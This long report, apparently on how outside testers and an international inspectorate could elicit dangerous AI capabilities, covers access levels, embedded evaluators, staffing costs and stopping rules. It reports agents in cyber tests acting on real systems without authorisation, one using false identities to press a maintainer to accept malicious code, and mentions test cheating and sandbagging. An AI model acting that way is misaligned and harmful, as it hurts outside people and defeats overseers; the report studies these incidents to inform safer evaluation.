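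Automated testing can tolerate a much less accurate judge in cyber than in biology, because a hacking test is easier to repeat than a laboratory experiment. If the judge wrongly blames a failed hacking attempt on a broken tool, the tester can run it again for about $10, AISI's average for a long run. The tester should also rerun some ordinary failures, since extra tries will raise any model's score. Repeating a laboratory experiment because of a false alarm could take weeks.

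### Whether the gap is closing everywhere

Recent results from all three fields suggest that agents are catching up with people on work that software can score. Agents broke into Zero Energy without help, rebuilt biological AI tools from published papers, and beat experienced researchers' ideas for fixing misbehaving models. These results are weak evidence about work that takes an expert days to judge.

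The series of tests that included the Transect run provides evidence on that kind of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

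The agents did all the engineering, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to fail at it. They did badly at choosing what to pursue. One agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

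Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so this could be another case of agents giving up too early, but the papers still failed after Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents an extra day. A run with a different model (GPT-5.6 Sol) and scaffold went wrong in similar ways. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and two research questions are a very small sample. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since, so the result may be out of date.

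Biology has a similar divide between SecureBio's well-documented procedures and its creative tasks. The gap therefore seems to depend more on how quickly someone can check the work than on the field. This is only indirect evidence about elicitation, but a tester without a score, like a researcher, has to decide which approaches deserve more time. An agent that drops a research idea after one weak experiment would probably drop a promising scaffold just as quickly.

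Better AI judges could close much of this gap by providing the missing score. In the research tests, the AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human authors but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. Since both papers were bad, the tests couldn't show whether the reviewers can recognise a good one. If they can, automated testers should improve quickly at open-ended AI research. Laboratory biology would benefit less, because a better judge wouldn't make the experiments faster.

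## What developers know that outside testers do not

In cyber, biology and AI research, a developer's own staff start with a large advantage over any outside tester. They know how they trained the model, have versions of it that nobody else has, and use it for months before its release. An automated tester could therefore match the best outside experts and still get less from the model than its developer could.

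### What each advantage is worth

Staff familiar with the training data and methods know which tools and answer formats the model was trained to use. An outsider has to find these by trial and error, and until then the model may fail for trivial reasons. Worked examples helped the small models in Rank and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, probably in part by showing them the expected format. An outsider also can't tell whether the model saw the test questions during training, which can make its score too high.

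Developers build scaffolds to suit their own models. In the same experiment, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored more than twice as high in OpenAI's scaffold as in a general-purpose one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said in October that a better scaffold could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Outsiders can use the scaffolds that companies release, but not the ones that staff have built for themselves.

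A tester without a safeguards-off version of the model loses points when the model refuses a task, which is why GPT-5 scored zero in one scaffold on the university network. Getting past the safeguards also takes more messages, about ten times as many for most tasks in Anthropic's tests of Anvil.

Permission to fine-tune matters most when a model may be hiding an ability. Without it, the blue team in AISI's auditing game missed Cedar.

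Developers can also read all the reasoning a model writes while it works on a problem, which they often hide from the public. Reading it doesn't raise the model's test score, but it can show whether the model misread the task, gave up or held back. OpenAI let METR review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI reviewer caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

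More computing power allows longer runs and more attempts. AISI's hacking agents solved some tasks only with the larger token budget. Most outside testers could afford that budget, but few could afford a large round of reinforcement learning, which may be the only way to train a model on a task that nobody can demonstrate.

Outside testers also have less time with a model than its developer does. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that METR had little time to test o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, and expected that more elicitation effort would have produced higher scores. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra. Over several months of ordinary work, a developer's staff will sometimes see a model do something they thought it couldn't, and each time they get an idea for a test that an outsider might never think of.

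These losses don't simply add up, because one advantage can substitute for another. Fine-tuning can teach a model the right format, and ten tries can make up for a clumsy prompt. Outsiders also have their own strengths. A virologist may know better than an engineer what to ask, and a tester who works with several companies' models can use a technique learned on one to test another. On a narrow target, one of Rank and colleagues' agents beat Google's own version of a Gemma model.

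An automated tester can use a scaffold, a version of the model without safeguards or a bigger budget as soon as the developer provides it. What staff have learned by using the model is harder to pass on, because much of it is in private messages or was never written down. An agent could read months of those messages in a day, which no visiting expert could do, but a company will probably be more willing to let an expert talk to its staff than to let an agent read their messages.

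### From the public product to the full weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's inner workings, and white-box access includes the weights. "De facto white-box" access falls between those two and lets a tester run any operation on the model without being able to copy it. The table below splits black-box access in two, because the public product and a version with its safeguards turned off can produce very different scores.

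| Level of access | What the tester gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Prompts and answers, with refusals and filters in place | Question sets and hand-written attacks |
| Safeguards-off version | Prompts and answers without those protections | A measure of what the model can do, whatever it would normally refuse |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks that build on small changes in those probabilities |
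| De facto white-box | Any operation on the model except copying it | Fine-tuning, steering and study of internal signals |
| White-box | The weights themselves | A copy that the tester can keep and run anywhere |

Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to information about how a company built and uses a model, and they treat it as a separate kind of access. This information includes source code, training data, documentation and internal test results, and a tester could have it at any level of access in the table. Their scheme dates from January 2024, before models commonly wrote out long reasoning, and has no separate category for raw reasoning text.

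### Whether prompts and answers are enough

Casper and colleagues compare black-box testing to judging a program without reading or changing its source code. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so the tester has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a rare failure. The tester also can't examine the model separately from its filters. Like METR's guidelines, Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test could adjust the model to it. With deeper access, a tester can search for weaknesses much more efficiently by using the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. The tester can also fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities.

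The auditing game later supported the point about fine-tuning. The case for using gradients and other internal information is weaker when the aim is to get a model's best performance on a task. AISI's agents, for example, took over Zero Energy with tools, a large token budget and the safeguards switched off, apparently without anyone examining the models' internals. Internal access is most useful when a model fails and the tester suspects it could have succeeded.

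*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any model, carry less risk than deeper access, and show how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since a minimum can be necessary without being enough. But showing how a system behaves in practice is more useful for testing a public product than for finding the most a model can do, because a thief or a government with the weights wouldn't be using the public product.

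More recent work adds that the timing of access matters as well as its depth. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. It argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught incidents like the recent one involving Hugging Face. If an agreement limits what a company may possess, and not just what it may release, a test of the final version comes too late.

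### Outside testers inside the companies

Companies have given some outsiders early access for years. OpenAI has supported outside tests of unfinished versions since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the launch candidates. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning text for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

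In September, leading companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-level access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promise but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team had begun to receive this access. Six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. These categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом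 на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations. All of them can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Some of the terms |
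|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings | Training runs, through the models' internal signals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
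| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with nothing published about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. Its staff will have raw reasoning text from a few models, many transcripts from earlier runs, and permission to use some of their own tools. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

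Transluce also says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the programme exists but argues that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Other researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible.

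These arrangements show that companies can let outsiders see unreleased models, training records and raw reasoning when they want to, but not how much more capability outsiders can draw out with that access. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and METR's first report from inside Anthropic was about how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

An automated tester brought inside the developer would also need a model to run on, and if a rival company hosts that model, the rival would receive every message the tester reads about the target. The developer could offer its own model, but the inspectorate would then depend on the company it was inspecting. An openly published model running on the developer's servers would avoid both problems, though it would probably be a weaker tester. Any of these models might also refuse part of the work because of its safeguards.

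### The companies' reasons for limits

Companies worry that outsiders could leak or steal a model's weights. Casper and colleagues reply that testers can work through restricted software interfaces or in secure rooms, with legal penalties for leaks. According to their comparison of techniques, this "de facto white-box access" allows everything that full white-box access does except copying the model. The main drawback is that other teams can't easily check the work. Solaiman notes that reproducing a test may require the weights, so a second team might have to go through the same approval process.

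Trade secrets are harder to deal with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic couldn't supply the unredacted report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

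The concern about accelerating rivals is partly about safety, since publishing a faster way to build AI could make the race worse. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from a body that could read them in confidence. OpenAI has accepted a limited form of confidential disclosure. Transluce's complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, although that committee belongs to the same organisation.

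Anthropic also says that some information could help malicious actors. This is a strong reason to withhold a model's answers about viruses, but a much weaker reason to withhold how the tester obtained them. A tester could usually publish the hours, token budget, number of tries and kind of fine-tuning without giving anyone instructions for causing harm. Casper and colleagues consider these details necessary for interpreting an audit.

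Some limits may have more to do with controlling what the public learns. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that both companies tried to control what independent auditors published. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, so METR has better terms than some other evaluators.

Access is also voluntary unless a law or an agreement requires it. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. White wrote in a letter in December that the company greatly valued its work with AISI and looked forward to continuing it.

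### The dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality rules also affect what staff can tell outsiders. In early October, Abdullahi (*OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, 2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information. The Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026) named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

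The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, which Korbak considered part of the job. The public doesn't have enough evidence to tell who is right. Either way, staff who are unsure what they are allowed to say will probably say less, and an outsider may then miss a useful prompt or an ability that staff noticed by chance.

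Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

### When outsiders and developers disagree

There are few public cases of a developer and an outsider testing the same version of a model on the same tasks with the same budget. The better-documented disagreements are about what to conclude from the developer's own data.

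In August 2026, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

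METR had also disagreed with Anthropic's February 2026 report, originally finding that it didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. Anthropic then planned to revise the report. METR's reviewers had access to five passages that were missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR took the more worried view both times. That may partly reflect which disputes become public, since an evaluator has little reason to object when a company overstates a danger. Outsiders also sometimes agree with developers, as when AISI's results on Zero Energy supported OpenAI's decision to class its two Astra models as "Critical" for hacking.

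METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration came from underrating the older models. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

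### The incentive to stop early

Companies want high scores on most tests because good results sell models. But on a test for a dangerous ability, a high score can delay a release or require expensive security. A company can keep the score down by using a plain scaffold, counting refusals as failures or ending the runs early, all without tampering with the model or lying about the result.

Suppose a capability threshold is set at a 20% success rate, and a model performs as in AISI's illustration, succeeding 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. With 10 million tokens, it would succeed about 17.5% of the time. A company that stopped testing there could truthfully report a score below the threshold, even though the model would reach 30% with five times as many tokens.

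Engineers who get a disappointing score on a coding test will look for a bug or a better prompt, but they may accept a low score on a virology test. This difference can arise without anyone at the company planning it.

There is little public evidence of how often developers under-elicit their own models. OpenAI's "Critical" rating suggests that companies will sometimes report an unwelcome result. But OpenAI wrote that threshold itself and has much control over what happens when a model crosses it. A company would have a stronger reason to under-elicit if an international agreement forced it to stop using its best model.

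An evaluator inside the company could look for underestimated abilities by comparing how the company tests each one. If the coding tests get 50 million tokens, repeated tries and a custom scaffold, while the virology tests get one plain question each, the virology score is probably too low. The evaluator could report the mismatch even if the company redacted the scaffold's details. For GPT-5, METR relied on a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, which increased its confidence that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. An embedded evaluator could check such assurances against the test records.

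The inspectorate could use an automated tester as a simple outside check on a developer's testing. The tester would lack most of the developer's advantages, so if it beat the developer's reported score under the same rules, the developer's testing was probably too weak. The inspectorate would learn much less from a lower score, because the developer should score higher anyway.

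## Staff and money for an international testing body

An inspectorate would need staff and a budget to check developers' results itself. The size and funding of existing public testers give a rough idea of what is realistic.

### What existing bodies have

AISI's parent department had one AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024, AISI had over 30, and it now lists over 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. In October, the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gave no spending period, so the amount can't be converted into a yearly budget.

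The American centre, CAISI, is much smaller and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's budget at $11.0 million and the request for fiscal year 2027 at $28.0 million. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

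The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025. Many of them were lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so only some tested models.

Older inspectorates are larger. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has had a little under 300 inspectors in recent years. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has had somewhat more than 100. Their inspectors travel to sites and measure physical material, so their numbers are a poor guide to how many people AI testing would need. But these agencies show that governments will pay for inspectors in the hundreds when they care enough about an agreement.

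### How many expert testers an inspectorate would need

Let M be the number of models to test in a year, F the number of fields, h the expert hours for each test of one model in one field, and H the hours that one person works in a year. The number of full-time expert testers is

N = (M × F × h) / H.

Suppose the inspectorate tests 30 models a year in three fields and spends 430 hours on each test, as long as participants spent on one of Anthropic's bug bounties. Testing would take 30 × 3 × 430 = 38,700 hours a year. If each tester works 1,600 hours a year, the inspectorate would need about 24 testers, or eight for each field. At $150 an hour, the rate for the researchers in Chen and colleagues' alignment study, they would cost about $5.8 million a year.

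Doubling the number of models, the number of fields or the hours per test would double the number of testers needed to 48, and halving any one of them would cut it to 12. The inspectorate would need 194 testers if all three doubled and 3 if all three halved.

The hours per test are the hardest to choose. In AISI's auditing game, the blue team spent 240 hours on five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, three testers could do the whole year's work, but the team judged only two of the five models correctly, which suggests that 48 hours is too few. The bug bounty found few severe weaknesses, so 430 hours may also be too few.

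Thirty models a year is also ambitious. By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models in two years, or about 15 a year. For 15 models a year, the formula gives a minimum of 12 testers, while AISI has over 100 technical staff. The formula counts only the people who run the tests, and many of AISI's staff research other subjects, build tests or write software.

Models also don't arrive at a steady rate. SecureBio had 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra. At 40 hours a week, that is about 103 hours per person, so a 430-hour test would need about four people in each field. Eight people per field could test two models at once. If three companies submitted models in the same two weeks, one would have to wait, and spare virologists couldn't help with the hacking tests.

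### The bill for automated runs

The same inspectorate could run an agent on a test like Zero Energy 12 times for each model. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, testing 30 models would cost 12 × 30 × $168 = $60,480.

That pays for one test in one field, while the 24 experts cover three. Testing all three fields at the same price would cost about $181,000, which is still only about 3% of the experts' pay. At GPT-6 Astra's median of $429 a run, it would cost about $463,000.

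Costs could also rise as tests get harder. In July, AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If runs needed ten times as many tokens, testing three fields would cost $1.8 million.

AI companies might give an inspectorate its tokens for free. According to HM Treasury's announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. If an inspectorate accepted a similar gift, its ability to test would depend on the goodwill of the companies it inspects, so the agreement should require companies to provide the tokens.

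The bigger problem with the $60,480 is that it leaves out staff. Someone has to build the tests, read the records and make sure the agents don't do anything harmful. Incidents that came to light in summer 2026 showed how much work that last task can involve.

### Agents that acted on real systems

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had accessed Hugging Face's systems during testing. Anthropic then reviewed the records of 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found three incidents involving six runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had compromised real systems at three organisations during tests run with Irregular. The earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months.

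AISI discovered an incident of its own on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in early August, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

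About 8% of AISI's runs involved unauthorised action, compared with roughly one in 23,500 of Anthropic's. An inspectorate that made 1,080 runs a year (12 for each of 30 models in each of three fields) would have about 89 runs with unauthorised action at AISI's rate, and about a 4% chance of having any at Anthropic's. Neither rate is a good forecast, because the two sets of tests had different tasks and conditions, and most of AISI's cases came from one agent's sustained effort. But even the lower rate isn't negligible for a body whose authority would suffer badly if its own test harmed a member state.

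People did most of the work of responding. AISI's team began examining the agent's activity within minutes of a security alert and had stopped every run within an hour. Over the following days, staff checked all 122 runs by hand and with automated scans. They also worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. They then began auditing past tests for similar behaviour.

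The UK AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and took about two months to resume most testing, at the start of October. Several of its teams worked on the security changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and some of that work was still unfinished. An inspectorate with a dozen staff doesn't have several teams to spare. If it tested 30 models a year at a steady rate, five would come due for testing during a two-month pause.

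Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it now asks of organisations that test these models with reduced cyber safeguards. They have to check the test environment under close human supervision before they begin, confirm that each task can be solved, and tell the model what is out of bounds. Software then has to monitor every run, stop any that goes out of bounds and alert a person. People still have to prepare the test and respond to the alerts.

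Answering alerts can be a large job. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic used software to flag faulty training tasks and staff to review the flags, but new problems arrived faster than the staff could deal with them. The company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. An inspectorate with too few reviewers would probably make the same mistake.

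Investigations also take up outside experts' time. Anthropic says METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's three incidents runs for an initial eight weeks, and AISI also intended to have METR review AISI's own incident. An inspectorate that relied on METR might find it busy when several testers had incidents at the same time.

Newer models won't necessarily need less watching. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

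### The people behind an automated test

A rough staffing estimate for automated testing has to include this work. The run time below comes from Zero Energy, and most of the other figures are assumptions.

| Work | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | One new test a year in each field, by five people over five months | 10,000 |
| Securing the test environment | Two full-time engineers | 3,200 |
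| Watching runs | 90 batches of 12 simultaneous runs, 15.4 hours each, with two people on duty | 2,772 |
| Reading records | 1,080 runs at two hours each | 2,160 |
| Total | | 18,132 |

That is about 11 full-time staff. At $150 an hour, they would cost $2.7 million. Adding the runs would bring the total to $2.9 million, or 16 times the cost of the runs alone.

The assumption about building is probably the least certain. Zero Energy took five months, but a team of five is a guess. AISI had spent thousands of hours building its first sets of tests by November 2024, which is at least the same order of magnitude as the assumption. The figure of two hours of reading per run is based on software having already picked out the important passages, since nobody could read a 70-million-token transcript in that time. Some human reading is unavoidable, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability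 tests and a false success can look identical to a real one in the scores.

Expert testers need much of this building and security work too. They need something to test the model on, and a target model acting as an agent can attack a real system whether a person or a program wrote its instructions. A person who approves every action can stop a bad one, as in AISI's cloud exercise, but that takes far more of their time. With the building and security work included, the expert team would grow from 24 people to 32 and cost about $7.8 million. Automated testing would then cost a little over a third as much as the expert team, rather than the 3% implied by the token bill.

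Changes in the assumptions also affect the two methods differently. The table gives the number of full-time staff, starting from 24 expert testers and 11 people supporting automated tests.

| Assumption | Expert testers if halved | Expert testers if doubled | Automated-test staff if halved | Automated-test staff if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 models | 12 | 48 | 10 | 14 |
| Three fields | 12 | 48 | 7 | 21 |
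| 430 expert hours per test | 12 | 48 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,600 working hours a year | 48 | 12 | 23 | 6 |
| Five months to build a test | 24 | 24 | 8 | 18 |
| Two hours to read each record | 24 | 24 | 11 | 13 |
| $168 per run | 24 | 24 | 11 | 11 |

Nobody works 3,200 hours a year, but 800 hours of actual testing is realistic for staff who also train, travel and write reports.

The number of models affects the cost of automated testing much less, because most of the work is building tests that the inspectorate can use on every model. Testing an extra model in all three fields would cost about $31,000 with automation and about $194,000 with experts. An inspectorate that expects many more models therefore has a good reason to automate.

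Adding fields is expensive either way, and so is replacing tests sooner, which may be necessary if models keep mastering them as quickly as they mastered Zero Energy. Adding a second new test per field each year would bring the automated-test staff to about 18.

### A small core with automated testers

The cheapest option is a permanent staff of about a dozen who build tests, run automated testers and check the results. They could treat every country's models the same way and repeat a test whenever a developer updated its model. The budget would be easily affordable, since even CAISSI's $11.0 million is nearly four times as much.

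A core team this small would do best in cyber, where software can confirm success, and worst at judging creative biology or a long research project. With about four people for each field, it might have only one virologist, and nobody could judge virology answers if that person were absent. An incident like AISI's could also stop most of the team's work, because the people who build the tests would have to investigate what happened.

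The amount that experts would add to the core's results can also change with each new model, so without regular expert tests, the inspectorate would be correcting its scores with increasingly outdated figures.

### A standing body of experts

A permanent team of about 32 could test every model by hand and get to know each company's models over several years. Companies might also share more with permanent staff bound by strict confidentiality rules than with a changing group of visitors.

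The team would cost $7.8 million, which is small compared with AISI's extra £120 million, so recruiting staff would probably be harder than funding them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has recruited top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. That is encouraging, but AISI can offer early access to the most advanced models and time for research. An international body whose staff only ran inspections would attract fewer candidates. If it had to pay $300 an hour, the team would cost $15.6 million.

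Permanent experts can also fall behind. A virologist who leaves the laboratory or a hacker who stops hacking will know less about current practice after a few years. Hiring experts for fixed terms would bring in newer knowledge, but the team would lose some experience each time someone left.

The team would probably use automated testers anyway, as skilled testers already do. Experts would then have more time for the tasks that the software had failed, and might achieve more in 430 hours than participants in the bug bounty did in the same time.

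### A core that calls on outsiders

AISI began in a similar way. In February 2024, it had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations. An inspectorate would have more potential partners now, because ten other countries have set up similar institutes, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The institutes also have practice working together. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in 2026.

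If a permanent core staff ran automated tests on all 90 combinations of model and field and called in outside experts for a third of them, the experts would work 12,900 hours a year, the equivalent of eight full-time testers. At $200 an hour, the rate for professionals in the ARTEMIS study, they would cost about $2.6 million.

| Staffing model | Permanent staff | Outside experts (full-time equivalent) | Cost a year |
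|---|---|---|---|
| Small core with automated testers | 11 | None | $2.9 million |
| Standing body of experts | 32 | None | $7.8 million |
| Core that calls on outsiders | 11 | 8 | $5.5 million |

These costs exclude managers, lawyers, interpreters, offices and the computing power for fine-tuning. On these figures, outsiders are cheaper than a standing body unless the inspectorate needs outsiders for more than about 63% of its tests.

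The main difficulty is independence, because national institutes answer to governments that may have a stake in the result. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers. Even if their technical work didn't change, another government could reasonably doubt a favourable finding about an American model. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading US models, but China might not accept those institutes as judges of whether it was keeping an agreement.

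It would help if the inspectorate required each team to include experts from at least two countries with different interests. Its own staff could choose the tasks and grade the results. The inspectorate would also have to check contractors for conflicts of interest. Irregular, for example, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives it valuable experience but also makes those companies important to its business.

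The other weak point is availability, because institutes will be busiest when an important model appears, which is also when the inspectorate will want their staff. The inspectorate would need more than an informal promise of help. It could pay a retainer for a fixed number of hours at short notice, and the agreement could oblige each government to lend a few specialists a year. Staff supplied either way would need security clearance and the companies' approval in advance, because an 18-day test leaves no time to arrange them.

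This third model seems the best of the three for most agreements, provided the core is larger than 11. The core needs at least two specialists in each field to decide which failures an expert should examine, explain the task to the visiting experts and recognise poor work. If the existing 11 are mainly engineers, adding six specialists brings the permanent staff to about 17 and the yearly cost to about $6.9 million. The six could also run a few full expert tests each year, which would keep the estimate of what automated testers miss up to date even when no outside expert was available.

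A standing body would be better if governments didn't trust one another's institutes enough to share results, or if companies refused to admit temporary staff. The small core alone would suit an agreement that covered only hacking, because the inspectorate would then mainly need engineers to build the next test and keep it secure.

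## When testers can stop

An inspectorate with a small staff can't test one model indefinitely, because every extra week delays testing of the next model. At present, testers decide when to stop mostly by judgement. AISI tells testers in its protocol to keep going until no known technique might still help, and METR asks them in its guidelines to declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically. Neither condition is a number that an outsider could check.

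Software testers have had the same problem for longer. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose automated testing program helps certify medical devices. The certification rules don't specify how much testing is required or what risk of a missed flaw is acceptable, and the company's researchers decided when to stop mostly from experience. Several numerical rules could support that decision, but each can mislead.

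### A level curve

The simplest rule is to plot the score against the test-time budget and stop when the curve is nearly flat. If S(T) is the score with a budget of T tokens, the growth over the last doubling is

g = [S(T) − S(T/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* treats growth as weak when g is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. Suppose a model scores 60.0% with 5 million tokens and 60.2% with 10 million. Then g is about 0.7, and the tester would stop. If the score had reached 61%, g would be 3.3 and the tester would continue.

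That cut-off is finer than some tests can measure. AISI ran 12 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, five times each. One more success among those 60 runs adds 1.7 points, which makes g about 5.5. On this test, a tester can stop under the rule only if no run first succeeds in the second half of the budget.

Curves can also flatten for different reasons. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Claude Opus 4 levelled off without feedback, but at the same budget it was still improving when the researchers told it whether each answer was right.

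Sometimes the remaining tasks are much longer than the ones the model has solved. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a week needs billions of tokens, according to The Decoder. Raising a budget from 50 million tokens to 100 million would not be enough for such tasks, so the curve could look flat even though a much larger budget would raise it again.

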